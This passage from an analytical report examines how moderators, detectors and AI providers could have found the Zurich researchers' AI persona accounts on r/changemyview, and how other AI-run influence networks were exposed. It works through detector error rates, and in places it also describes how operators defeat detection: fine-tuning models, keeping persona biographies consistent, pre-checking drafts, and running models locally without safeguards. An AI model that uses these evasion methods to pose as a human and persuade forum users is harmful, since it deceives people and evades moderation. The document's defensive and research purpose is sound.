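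The interviews also don't show how often the moderators' methods worked, because nobody tested the interviewees on texts of known origin. Lloyd and colleagues found it worrying that most interviewees were confident in their methods and unaware that these might be biased, for example against people writing in a second language. One r/news moderator was less confident and guessed that the team removed the obvious cases but missed many others.

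Recent research covers subreddits' rules about AI better than it covers how moderators enforce them, particularly against the prose of newer models. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that among the largest 1 percent of subreddits with any rules, almost 19 percent had a rule about AI. r/changemyview had one before most large forums did. But a rule doesn't give moderators a way to recognise violations. Elmas (2026), citing Lloyd and colleagues (2025), says that moderators often lack reliable automated tools.

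### The workload

MacGregor joined the team partly because its queue was getting too busy for the existing moderators. On the morning the researchers' message arrived, he had got up early to work on the backlog for an hour or two before his day job. The experiment had begun around the US presidential election, when the forum was particularly active. MacGregor put the traffic at "tens of thousands of comments a day", well above the researchers' figure of 7,000. His figure may describe busy days, but at either volume the moderators could read only a small part of what members wrote.

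He regrets not reporting the account he had recognised as a bot, but he doubts the team could have done much. He doesn't know whether they would have had the "bandwidth" to sort through 1,700 comments posted over four months.

That is probably too pessimistic about the account he had noticed. Each of the surviving accounts wrote perhaps 100 comments, or some 23,000 words, which take about an hour and a half to read. Reading them all would have taken most of MacGregor's morning session, but a moderator could have stopped much sooner if the claims began to conflict. The first 20 comments would have taken about 20 minutes. A report that explained his suspicion could have made those 20 minutes seem worthwhile, but one without an explanation would have looked like hundreds of others.

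His doubt is more convincing for the other 12 accounts. A contradiction in one profile would not have led the moderators to the others. They would have had to search for similar writing across the forum or ask Reddit's paid staff for help. The r/news moderator said staff have better tools for this, and a moderator of r/AskHistorians said staff had stopped an attack on that forum by bots using ChatGPT. But that attack was conspicuous. Reddit had already removed 21 of the Zurich accounts without finding the rest, so if the moderators had asked about one polite commenter, staff might have banned only that account.

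### Protecting the forum afterwards

Shortly after the researchers' apology, MacGregor told Community Signal that the moderators had not finished the work needed to protect the forum from inauthentic content. They also hadn't settled whether they could notify everyone who had interacted with the accounts. Drawing on his background in emergency management, he compared r/changemyview to critical infrastructure, which becomes less accessible as its operators make it more secure. He didn't know how to solve this problem online.

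A minimum reputation score illustrates the difficulty. Subreddits can prevent users from posting until they have earned enough karma, the points Reddit awards largely for upvotes. This rule would have delayed a real abuse survivor who had opened a new account to speak anonymously. Lloyd and colleagues report that operators get around such rules by having automated accounts post frequently until they qualify. The Zurich accounts collected more than 20,000 upvotes on their comments, so they could probably have earned the required karma elsewhere on Reddit first without much trouble.

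## What text detectors and account histories could have revealed

A moderator can read only a small part of a busy forum, but a program can score every comment for signs that a language model wrote it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, scored more than 500,000 Reddit posts and comments in about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, 20,000 comments would take about six minutes. But every detector makes mistakes, and the Zurich comments were such a small share of the forum's traffic that even rare mistakes would have outnumbered them.

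### How Fast-DetectGPT scores a text

Fast-DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, is a good example because its method fits on one line and researchers have since tried it on Reddit comments. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually from among the likelier ones. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) People choose words for what they want to say, so they more often use one that a model would have rated as unlikely. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, turned this difference into a score:

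d(x) = (log p(x | x) − μ̃) / σ̃

Here x is the text, and p is the scoring model, a language model that estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. The term log p(x | x) is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities for the writer's words. The program also draws alternative words for every position, 10,000 sets by default, without changing the preceding text. These alternatives have a mean log-probability of μ̃ and a standard deviation of σ̃. The score d(x) is the number of standard deviations by which the log-probability of the writer's wording exceeds that mean. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and the program flags any text that scores above it.

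*Glimpse* (2024), a later paper on the same method, gives an example in which the word after "President" has a probability of 0.37 of being "Joe", 0.24 of being "Biden" and 0.11 of being "Donald". The logarithm of 0.37 is about −1, while the average logarithm over everything the model might have written next is below −1.5. A writer who chooses "Joe" therefore raises the score a little, while one who chooses a word with a probability of 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.9, lowers it a lot. A single word proves nothing, but small differences add up over a paragraph, which is why Fast-DetectGPT becomes more accurate as texts get longer.

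Subtracting μ̃ matters because some passages are predictable no matter who writes them. Almost everyone finishes "the United States of" the same way, so a high probability for the next word is not a sign that a machine wrote it.

In tests on news articles, machine-written passages scored around 3 and human ones close to 0. The detector also worked when Bao and colleagues had no access to the model that wrote the text and used a small public model for scoring instead. Moderators would have lacked that access too, since nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can see their models' full word probabilities. On short stories, Bao and colleagues caught 87 percent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones. GPT-4's stories were harder to detect, and catching 89 percent of them meant wrongly flagging nearly 10 percent of human ones.

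### Detectors that learn from examples

Other detectors are classifiers trained on thousands of texts known to be human-written or machine-written. Developers don't specify what the classifier should look for, so it can learn any pattern that separates the two groups, including quirks of one language model or one kind of writing, and may fail when these change. Bao and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. On GPT-4's stories, the larger version did worse than guessing.

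Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) cites a comparison in which a trained classifier handled unfamiliar topics and models better than detectors based on word probabilities. In the researchers' own test on posts from X, a classifier trained on matching examples was up to 99 percent accurate against ordinary models. The moderators of r/changemyview had no such examples from the Zurich experiment until it was over.

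Dawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 800 or 2,000 human tweets, as an operator might. The classifier's accuracy fell considerably even though it was trained on examples of the fine-tuned output, and detectors without such examples did especially badly. Fine-tuning removed many of the obvious signs of AI writing. Ordinary GPT-4o used far more emojis than people and wrote longer tweets, but both differences almost vanished after fine-tuning. The training took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26.

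That result matters for the Zurich experiment's Community Aligned condition, in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote the comments. If Dawkins and colleagues' finding about tweets also holds for long comments, roughly a third of the experiment's comments would have been much harder to detect than the rest.

### Error rates on Reddit comments

Ibrahim and Zaki ran the test closest to the Zurich case. They wanted to know whether AI-written text was filling up Reddit's advice forums, so they first measured how well their detectors could recognise it. They took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four models reply to each in casual prose of 120 to 300 words, about the length of most Zurich comments. They compared these replies with more than 56,000 human comments from similar communities.

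The table gives their results as AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen AI text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column is an estimate based on Ibrahim and Zaki's published averages and standard deviations, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

| Model that wrote the text | Fast-DetectGPT, posts | Fast-DetectGPT, comments | Binoculars, comments | Comments Fast-DetectGPT would catch at 1% false positives |
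|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.966 | 0.794 | 0.939 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.916 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.889 | 0.585 | 0.768 | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.875 | 0.552 | 0.698 | 1% |

Ibrahim and Zaki describe GPT-4o as the only one of the four models that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect in comments. The detector was reliable enough for their purpose, which was to measure shifts in the average score of thousands of comments, but not for a moderator judging a single comment. A threshold that cleared 99 percent of human comments would also miss 92 percent of GPT-4o's. For the other three models, the detector would flag AI comments hardly more often than human ones.

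AI-written comments are probably harder to detect than posts because a reply takes its subject and many of its words from the post it answers. The detector scores the reply without that post, so those words look less predictable than they were when the model wrote them. Giving the scoring model the original post might help, but Ibrahim and Zaki did not try this.

Binoculars, the second detector, compares how unlikely a text is under one model with how unlikely a closely related model's predictions are under the first. It did better on comments, and the same kind of estimate suggests it would catch about a third of GPT-4o's comments at a 1 percent false-positive rate. But its record on Claude is erratic. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a test in which Binoculars scored 0.55 on Claude's text and at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

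Ibrahim and Zaki tested only one of the three models behind the Zurich comments, GPT-4o. Nobody knows whether the tournament and the human review made the comments' word choices more or less predictable.

No one appears to have published the results of running a detector on the released Zurich comments. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments' identity claims and rhetoric, but not their detectability. A single graphics processor could score the archive in less than a minute. The scores would need to be compared with those of human replies from the same threads, but they would replace most of the guesswork here with a measurement.

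### Persuasive writing

A detector's false-positive rate on news or stories may not hold for writing meant to win an argument. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) provides a rare check, because it describes a detector built for Change.org petitions and tested on some from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detector labelled 8.8 percent of them AI-generated. Nearly all of these labels must have been wrong, since few petitioners had access to a capable language model at the time. The detector targeted the site's own writing tool, so the figure may not apply to other detectors, but it is almost nine times the 1 percent rate often used in detector studies.

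Detectors could also look for persuasion instead of machine authorship. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this called Persuaficial, with about 65,000 machine-written persuasive texts in six languages, some of them based on r/changemyview comments. Four language models judged whether each text was persuasive. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that the model flags.

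After a model rewrote human texts to make their persuasion more subtle, the F1 score for detecting it was 20 percent lower on average than for the originals. Persuasion was almost 10 percent easier to detect when a model wrote freely, perhaps because models overdo persuasion unless told to be subtle.

These figures provide little information about AI authorship, though the benchmark's title could suggest otherwise. They would also have been of little use to the moderators, because direct replies on r/changemyview have to challenge the OP, and a perfect persuasion detector would have flagged most of the human members too. The benchmark is more relevant to a forum on a topic like gardening, where a stream of subtly persuasive political comments would be out of place.

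### Twelve right, two hundred wrong

Suppose that r/changemyview received 20,000 comments a day and that 15 of them came from the AI persona accounts. The base rate, meaning the share of all comments that were AI-written, would be 0.075 percent. Suppose also that a detector caught 80 percent of AI comments and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones. Each day it would produce:

15 × 0.80 = 12 correct flags

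19,985 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false flags

Only 12 of 212 flags, or about 6 percent, would be correct. A moderator who removed every flagged comment would remove roughly 17 human comments for each AI comment. Checking the flags by hand would also be hard, because reading 212 comments as long as the Zurich experiment's takes about three and a half hours a day, and the moderator would have little evidence beyond the same text the detector had analyzed.

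The 80 percent is generous, and the forum's true volume is uncertain. The table shows how the outcome changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% caught, 1% false positives | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| The same, with 7,000 comments a day, the Zurich researchers' figure | 12 | 70 | 15% |
| 33% caught, the estimate for Binoculars on GPT-4o | 5 | 200 | 2% |
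| 8% caught, the estimate for Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4o | 1 | 200 | 0.6% |
| 80% caught, 8.8% false positives as on Change.org | 12 | 1,759 | 0.7% |

A detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.06 percent, with no drop in the share of AI comments it catches, for half of its flags to be correct at 20,000 comments a day. None of the detectors tested on Reddit performs nearly that well.

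Moderators could improve the odds that a flag is correct by skipping short comments, which are too short to score reliably anyway. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded comments of under 200 characters for this reason, which removed more than half of the comments in every group of communities they studied. If the same were true of r/changemyview, false flags would drop from 200 a day to fewer than 100, and nearly all the Zurich comments would still be checked because they were long enough. About seven in eight flags would still be wrong.

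### Adding up an account's comments

When AI text is rare, many of the texts a detector flags can be human-written, even if its false-positive rate is low. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) addresses this problem on the web by judging a whole website from the scores of many pages. The same approach can be applied to Reddit accounts, because language models write all of an AI persona account's comments, while a detector should wrongly flag only scattered comments by a person.

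The 33 accounts in the archive wrote an average of 46 comments each. Under the original assumptions, an AI account with that many comments would collect about 37 flags (46 × 0.80), while a typical human account would collect about 0.46 (46 × 0.01). If the detector's mistakes were independent, only about one person in 10,000 would reach five flags, so a moderator could investigate every account that did and rarely bother a real member.

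Pooling would even rescue a poor detector, given enough time. At a catch rate of 8 percent, an account that posts once a day would need about two months to reach five flags, and the experiment lasted four. (The threshold would have to depend on how much someone writes, since a human with 500 comments would also have about five flags.)

But the mistakes aren't independent, because a detector responds to how someone writes, and people tend to write the same way every time. An average false-positive rate of 1 percent could mean that the detector flags one in a hundred of everyone's comments, or that it flags 80 percent of the comments by one person in 80 and none by anyone else. In the second case, pooling comments doesn't help, because those people look like AI accounts however many of their comments the moderators add up. Among 10,000 active members there would be 125 such people, compared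 with the 13 Zurich accounts that got past Reddit's filters.

The truth must lie between these extremes, and there is good evidence that false positives do some harm. Bao and colleagues warn that detectors like theirs may flag non-native English speakers more often. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words to rule out an effect of length, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The gaps between groups are small, but differences between individuals can be much larger. Chambers and Kelley describe two writers, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, who tested several detectors on their own work and found false-positive rates far above those the makers advertise.

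The table gives a rough calculation of how much this matters if moderators average the Fast-DetectGPT scores of 46 comments per account, instead of counting flags, and set the threshold so that it wrongly catches 1 percent of human accounts. The calculation uses Ibrahim and Zaki's averages and standard deviations for comments, and assumes that a single model writes everything an AI account posts. The left column is the share of the variation in human scores that comes from differences between writers rather than between one person's comments.

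| Variation due to the writer | GPT-4o accounts caught | Claude Sonnet 4 accounts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nearly all | 95% |
| 5% | nearly all | 27% |
| 10% | 99% | 2% |
| 20% | 52% | almost none |
| 30% | 5% | almost none |

Pooling catches almost every GPT-4o account if personal style explains a tenth of the variation, but misses almost every one if style explains three tenths. We can't tell from either Reddit study which figure is closer to the truth, because Ibrahim and Zaki never collected authors' names, and Chambers and Kelley kept one post per author. Anyone with a few thousand pre-2022 comment histories could find out fairly quickly.

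Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Said That?*, measured the effect of pooling each user's detector scores, using real accounts from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu. On Quora, the commercial detector GPTZero classified 89.1 percent of individual answers correctly. Averaging its scores over all of a user's answers raised accuracy to 92.8 percent, and a small network trained to combine the scores reached 95.3 percent. Taking each user's single highest score lowered another detector's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.1 percent, probably because one false alarm is enough to misclassify a human who has written many answers.

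The improvement is real but much smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. It may also be overstated, because Cui and colleagues labelled whole accounts as human or AI. On Zhihu, they counted everything a user wrote as machine-written if the site had marked more than three of the user's first ten answers as suspect. Someone who used ChatGPT for half of their answers would therefore count as an AI throughout, which favours any method that treats each account as entirely human or entirely AI. The test also had equal numbers of AI and human users, so its accuracy figures don't reflect the base-rate problem.

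*TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs Fast-DetectGPT and an older detector over all of a user's tweets and records the scores' mean, spread, extremes and share above a threshold. It combines these with other information about the account. The spread could be informative in the Zurich case, because an account that used several models should have had more varied scores than one that used a single model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a related tool, StyloCPA, which searches a user's timeline for sudden changes of style that suggest somebody has sold or automated the account. The Zurich accounts seem to have been automated from the start, so there was no earlier human writing to compare, but StyloCPA might have detected a switch from one model to another.

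### Checking an account's life story

Moderators could also ignore the prose and check whether one person could have lived the life an account describes. A language model would copy each identity claim and its date from the account's comments, then look for pairs that can't both be true. Jaidka and Ahmed's coding of the archive has already shown that a model can extract such claims.

Comparing an account's identity claims with one another takes more computation than text detection. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims, so an account with 50 claims has 1,225 pairs to compare. The model could instead process the whole history at once, which would be around 10,000 words for 46 comments of the length used in the Zurich experiment. For 10,000 members, that would be 100 million words, and the work would continue as members posted, because each new claim has to be checked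 against all the old ones. It makes more sense to run the text detector first and examine only the accounts it flags. A person would still have to read each supposed contradiction in context.

False alarms would be common because real people's account histories often contain conflicting details. People change jobs, divorce, move abroad and get older. They make jokes that a program would treat as factual claims, or write "as a parent" about a stepchild and "I don't have kids" a month later. Some lie to win an argument. Dates resolve some of these cases, since a nurse in 2021 can be a teacher in 2024, but a program can't tell whether a lie was written by a person or an AI.

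If 5 percent of 10,000 genuine members had an apparent contradiction in their histories, the check would flag 500 of them alongside at most 13 AI persona accounts. It works better as a second filter, after the text detector. In the bad case above, the detector flags 125 genuine members along with all 13 AI accounts. If 5 percent of those members had apparent contradictions, about six would remain. If all 13 AI accounts contradicted themselves, the final list would have about 19 accounts, roughly two-thirds of them fake, and a volunteer could review it in an evening or two.

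The two checks complement each other because one tests the writing and the other tests whether an account's biographical details are consistent. A member who polishes every comment with ChatGPT would set off the text detector, but their history would still show one job and one home town. However, both checks may wrongly flag the same people. An immigrant who writes careful second-language English is more likely than most to set off the detector, and may also seem inconsistent by writing "in my country" about two different countries.

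Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. To find contradictions, moderators would have to compile a file on each member's age, work, family, health and location. The Zurich researchers infuriated the forum by doing much the same when they profiled OPs from their posting histories. Ibrahim and Zaki decided not to collect account histories because their sample included forums for grief, abuse survivors and people in crisis, where following individual accounts could have revealed who people were. Chambers and Kelley kept their posts private for a similar reason. They also describe another team that trained models to predict from tweets whether someone is autistic, and later deleted the models and the data.

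The members whom such a file could harm most are also likely to cause false alarms. Someone who describes an assault under a pseudonym may change the year, the city or their own age so that people they know won't recognise them. A consistency check would mark that person as suspicious for taking a sensible precaution, and a moderator who asked about it would be asking a survivor to prove the story. Checking only flagged accounts, and deleting the extracted claims afterwards, would reduce the harm but not remove it.

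All of this assumes an operator as careless about keeping biographies consistent as the Zurich team apparently was. A check for contradictions measures whether an account's claims agree with each other, not whether they are true. An operator who gives the model one invented life and a record of everything the account has already claimed could produce a history with fewer contradictions than most real people's. The operator could also leave personal claims out of most comments, which would give the program little to compare, or run each draft through the same check before posting it. Checking drafts would take the operator far less work than checking accounts takes the forum, because the operator would need to check only their own accounts.

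## How disclosure exposed the accounts, and how other AI persona networks were found

The Zurich researchers exposed their own accounts by writing to the moderators on 17 March 2025. They had promised in *Can AI Change Your View?* to do this once the experiment ended. Until then, nobody outside the team is known to have linked any of the 34 accounts to each other, including the 21 that Reddit had already hidden.

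### What the researchers handed over

In the part of the message quoted by the CMV Mod Team, the researchers wrote that they had used "multiple accounts" and that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", but they didn't say how many accounts or comments there were. They also provided more useful evidence, a link to the draft and a list that separated the active accounts from those Reddit had removed. When the moderators asked for the ethics committee's papers, the researchers shared those and the name of the principal investigator. MacGregor told Community Signal that they were "extremely forthcoming", which he found strange in people whose research was deceptive by design.

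The moderators first wondered whether the message was real, but the official university documents and the investigator's name persuaded them that it was. They then reviewed the listed accounts. MacGregor says that they could "validate everything", including that the comments were AI-generated, but he doesn't explain how. Reading the accounts was a weak check, because the moderators already expected to find AI text. Asking the researchers to post an agreed word from one of the active accounts would have proved who controlled it, but MacGregor doesn't mention such a test.

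The best confirmation that the study took place came from the university's ethics commission, which told the moderators in reply to their complaint that it had investigated the project and warned the principal investigator. A hoaxer could hardly have arranged that reply, but it confirmed only that the study had happened. The commission had no obvious way to know whether the list of accounts was complete.

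### Forty days of silence

The moderators told the forum's users 40 days after receiving the message. They needed several days to understand what had happened and, by MacGregor's estimate, about a week to agree on a response. The team normally decides by consensus, and members with backgrounds in research, AI and law had different views on what to demand. They wrote several drafts of the complaint. They spent most of the remaining month waiting for the university's reply.

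Some members later asked whether the moderators should have told them sooner. The delay left original posters who had argued with an invented person unaware of it for another 40 days. During that time, Reddit's filters caught none of the 13 active accounts, which the moderators had not yet asked Reddit to remove. The accounts had probably stopped posting by then, so the filters had little new activity to detect.

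### How the comments became public

At first, anyone could read the surviving accounts' comments on Reddit. The moderators invited members to look through the comments and deltas, and warned that Reddit might remove the accounts at any time. Reddit removed them within two days. Engadget reported that many of the comments had disappeared, though 404 Media had saved a copy of some. MacGregor later also listed the closed accounts.

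Jaidka and Ahmed say the fuller archive exists because Reddit authorised the moderators to release it. They have also published their own labelled version. The draft survives because Retraction Watch circulated a copy. Outsiders therefore depend on the few people who saved or released the evidence, and saving it independently has become harder. In August 2025, Willison noted that Reddit was blocking the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, from crawling its posts, comments and profiles. If members now delete their replies to the AI persona accounts, outsiders may have no saved copy of the conversation.

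The table shows how much of the researchers' account others can check.

| Question | Evidence outsiders can examine | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| What did the accounts write? | The released archive, 404 Media's copy and quotations in the press | The content of the 251 comments missing from the archive |
| Which accounts were involved? | Usernames on the moderators' lists and in the archive | Whether one team ran them all, which Reddit could test with its login records |
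| How many deltas did they earn? | OPs' replies, where these survive | The full total of 137 reported by The Decoder, if OPs have deleted their replies |
| Was the list of accounts complete? | No independent record | Whether the team left any account out |
| Which model wrote each comment? | The draft's general description of the pipeline | The model or experimental condition behind any particular comment |
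| Did a person review every comment? | The comments that the team posted | How carefully anyone read them, and what the reviewers rejected |

The share of accounts that Reddit removed depends on whether the researchers' list is complete. If they left out five accounts that Reddit hadn't removed, the share would fall from 62 to 54 percent. If they left out five that Reddit had removed, it would rise to 67 percent. The researchers probably didn't conceal accounts from the main experiment, since they wanted to publish the results and the university was investigating them. Test accounts from before November 2024 would have been easier to overlook. MacGregor admits to a "nagging doubt" about whether there was more to find but doesn't believe there was a second, hidden experiment.

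These gaps are hard to fill because the researchers are anonymous. They declined to answer 404 Media's questions and referred its reporters to the university, which would not name the researchers or their department.

Jaidka and Ahmed write that the accounts were told not to prioritise ethics in their persuasive exchanges, but they may have misread the models' instructions, which are not fully known. The prompt that 404 Media printed tells a model not to worry about "ethical implications", but that model's task was to profile users, not to write comments. The researchers may have given a similar instruction to the models that drafted the replies, but the published prompt doesn't show that they did.

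### Refusal messages and the fox8 botnet

Other operators have exposed their accounts by accident. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, traced a network of 1,140 accounts on Twitter (now X) that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They started from a common mistake, which is to let software post whatever a language model produces. Commercial models often answer forbidden requests with a stock refusal that identifies them as AI, and the refusal then appears under the name of a supposed human.

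Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. The phrase alone was a poor test, because 76 of the 100 accounts they examined by hand appeared to be people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news publishers. The three sites shared an IP address and had been registered within two days of each other. The researchers then collected every account that linked to any of the sites and named the network fox8 after one of them.

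The accounts also looked like a group. On average, each followed about 13 others in the network. The chance that one would reply to another was 0.2 percent, compared with 0.016 percent among other accounts that had posted the same phrase. Many used stolen selfies to look like real people.

The accounts were much harder to recognise individually. Botometer, a tool for spotting automated Twitter accounts, rated nearly all of them as human. OpenAI's text detector did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, but only in a test with equal numbers of bots and humans. When they applied the same threshold to 1,986 random accounts, the detector flagged 815. They checked the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. This is a real example of the base-rate problem in the r/changemyview calculations.

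Refusals probably would not have exposed the Zurich accounts. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 self-revealing tweets, roughly 1 percent of what the fox8 accounts wrote themselves. At that rate, the Zurich accounts would have posted about 18 self-revealing comments, but the tournament and the human review should have stopped most of them. Anyone with the archive can search it for refusal phrases. Finding several would cast serious doubt on the claim that a person read every comment. The tournament alone could have removed them, so a search that found none would prove little.

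The r/changemyview accounts also had no obvious website to promote and no need to boost each other's posts. The Zurich draft cites the fox8 study in its warning that AI botnets could blend into communities. The study supports that warning for accounts examined one at a time, but the fox8 accounts' links and interactions made their network fairly easy to map once Yang and Menczer had noticed it.

### What a model provider can see

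A company that runs a language model can see requests to write comments before anyone posts them, which gives it evidence that a forum's members lack. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group's operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the comments on X. In another part of the campaign, the operators posed as Chinese immigrants to the United States, including students, mothers and clerks.

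The operators also used ChatGPT to edit reports on their own work, which described how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity to hide their coordination from platforms. These precautions didn't hide it from OpenAI, which had both the plans and the comments. OpenAI doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the group, so it is unclear whether the reports led it to the operators or only added to the evidence against them.

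An AI provider can connect accounts that have nothing visible in common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users with links to Rybar, a Russian network, generated batches of comments. Accounts on X and Telegram with no open connection to Rybar then posted them.

The Zurich accounts would have left similar evidence with OpenAI, whose GPT-4o wrote many of their comments. To fine-tune the model, the researchers presumably had to give OpenAI a file of comments that had earned deltas. If the researchers wrote none of the text themselves, as they said, the posted comments should have matched the model's output almost word for word. OpenAI could probably have found many of the accounts quickly by searching Reddit for that text.

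But OpenAI would have needed a reason to search. A request for a civil argument against someone's view looks much like homework or debate practice, and the researchers claimed in the profiling prompt that the users had consented. They also used models from three companies, so each provider had at most part of the evidence. Meta may not have received any of the prompts, because its model, Llama 3.1, is free to download. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use several AI models at different stages of their work.

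### Signs of coordination

Some of the China-linked accounts on X falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. They apparently did not use OpenAI's models to write these posts, so OpenAI connected them with the second group through their behaviour rather than its own records. They reposted that group's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X seems to have suspended them independently, which suggests that its own checks could detect them too.

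The Zurich accounts, by contrast, avoided each other. If they had chosen threads independently, their 1,532 archived comments would have included about 80 cases in which two accounts answered the same post, assuming the earlier rough estimate of about 115 new r/changemyview threads a day. In the archive, at most 17 threads contain more than one of their comments. Unconnected people would probably overlap more than chance predicts, because popular threads attract many of them.

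The accounts' reply times may have formed another pattern. The software drew every delay from the same bell curve, so all the accounts should show similar gaps between a thread's opening and their replies. Real people check the forum at different times, so their delays would vary much more.

Neither pattern would have helped a moderator find the accounts. With 13 accounts, 80 overlaps would mean about one for each pair over four months, and two members can easily go that long without meeting. Only someone who already had the 13 names could have noticed the avoidance. Reddit could have looked for groups of accounts with similar reply times, but it would have had to compare a very large number of members.

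### Seven journalists and their location labels

Information outside a persona's own posts can also expose it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped an Iranian operation it named "Bogus Bylines", according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

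One of the journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, called himself an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X showed his account connecting through a West Asian version of its Android app, and Instagram showed his account as based in Iran. These labels gave editors a good reason to ask questions, although an American can work in Iran. OpenAI also had ChatGPT records, and it isn't clear that anyone would have noticed the labels without those records.

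The same kind of label might have exposed some of the Zurich accounts. Several wrote as though they lived in the United States, and repeated connections from Switzerland would have seemed inconsistent with that. Reddit could have made this comparison without showing members anyone's location. It would not have worked if the team hid its location, and a mismatch would not have proved that an account was fake, since many Americans live abroad.

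OpenAI also banned Russian operators who mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that this shortcut "helped get them caught", according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports were useful evidence but unreliable about the operation's success, because the operators asked the model to find incidents they could claim credit for, even ones they had nothing to do with, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Zurich researchers faced more outside scrutiny and had less reason to invent activity, but they too stood to benefit if their accounts appeared persuasive and hard to detect.

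### Why the known cases give no detection rate

These networks became known because their operators made mistakes or because someone had access to unusually good records. Networks without such weaknesses are less likely to appear in a study or a company's report. Yang and Menczer therefore say fox8 is probably "the tip of the iceberg".

The numbers in the table are invented to show how little one can infer about the total number of networks from the known cases. In this example, investigators find 60 percent of careless networks but only 2 percent of careful ones.

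| Careless networks | Careful networks | Networks found | Networks still hidden | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 62 | 138 | 31% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,020 | 7% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 160 | 4,940 | 3% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of hidden networks grows about 36 times, while the number found less than triples. To calculate the share found from the number found, an observer would also need to know how many careful operators exist and how often investigators catch them. The known cases also make operators look more careless than they are. In the top row, careless networks make up half of all networks but 60 of the 62 that investigators find.

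Yang and Menczer faced a smaller version of this problem within fox8. Four-fifths of the self-revealing tweets came from requests for harmful or negative content. That share may overstate how much of the network's content was abusive, because those are the requests a model is most likely to refuse. The operators may have made many more harmless requests that produced no self-revealing tweets.

The methods that exposed these networks may also become less useful. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* describes operators who used freely downloadable Chinese models, in most cases with safeguards switched off. The models opened social media accounts and posted with very little human help. In the Iranian campaign, accounts posing as ordinary Americans attracted nearly 80,000 followers. A model without safeguards is unlikely to produce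 the refusals that exposed fox8, and an operator who runs it on their own computers leaves no logs with the model's developer. Technology companies and US intelligence still learned of these campaigns, so operators can make other mistakes.

The Zurich case is unusual because the researchers listed the accounts that nobody had caught. Most studies of exposed networks start with the accounts investigators found and cannot count the ones they missed. The Zurich list includes both the 21 accounts Reddit removed and the 13 it did not. If the list is complete, the experiment used 34 accounts.

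It still describes only one operator. If we count by network, the sample is one, and outsiders had not exposed it before the disclosure. If the chance of exposing a network like this were q, the chance of missing it would be 1 − q. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one missed network therefore rules out only values of q above 95 percent.

Even that calculation treats the Zurich network as a random draw from all AI persona networks, which it was not. The researchers were harder to catch than the fox8 operators because they avoided repeated posts in the same thread, had people check the comments and promoted no website. They may have been easier to catch than a government that runs its own models, because they used a few dozen accounts on one closely moderated forum and had no apparent need to hide their requests from model providers. They also always planned to disclose the accounts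 because they wanted to publish, whereas an operator who plans to keep using the accounts has no such reason to hand over a list.
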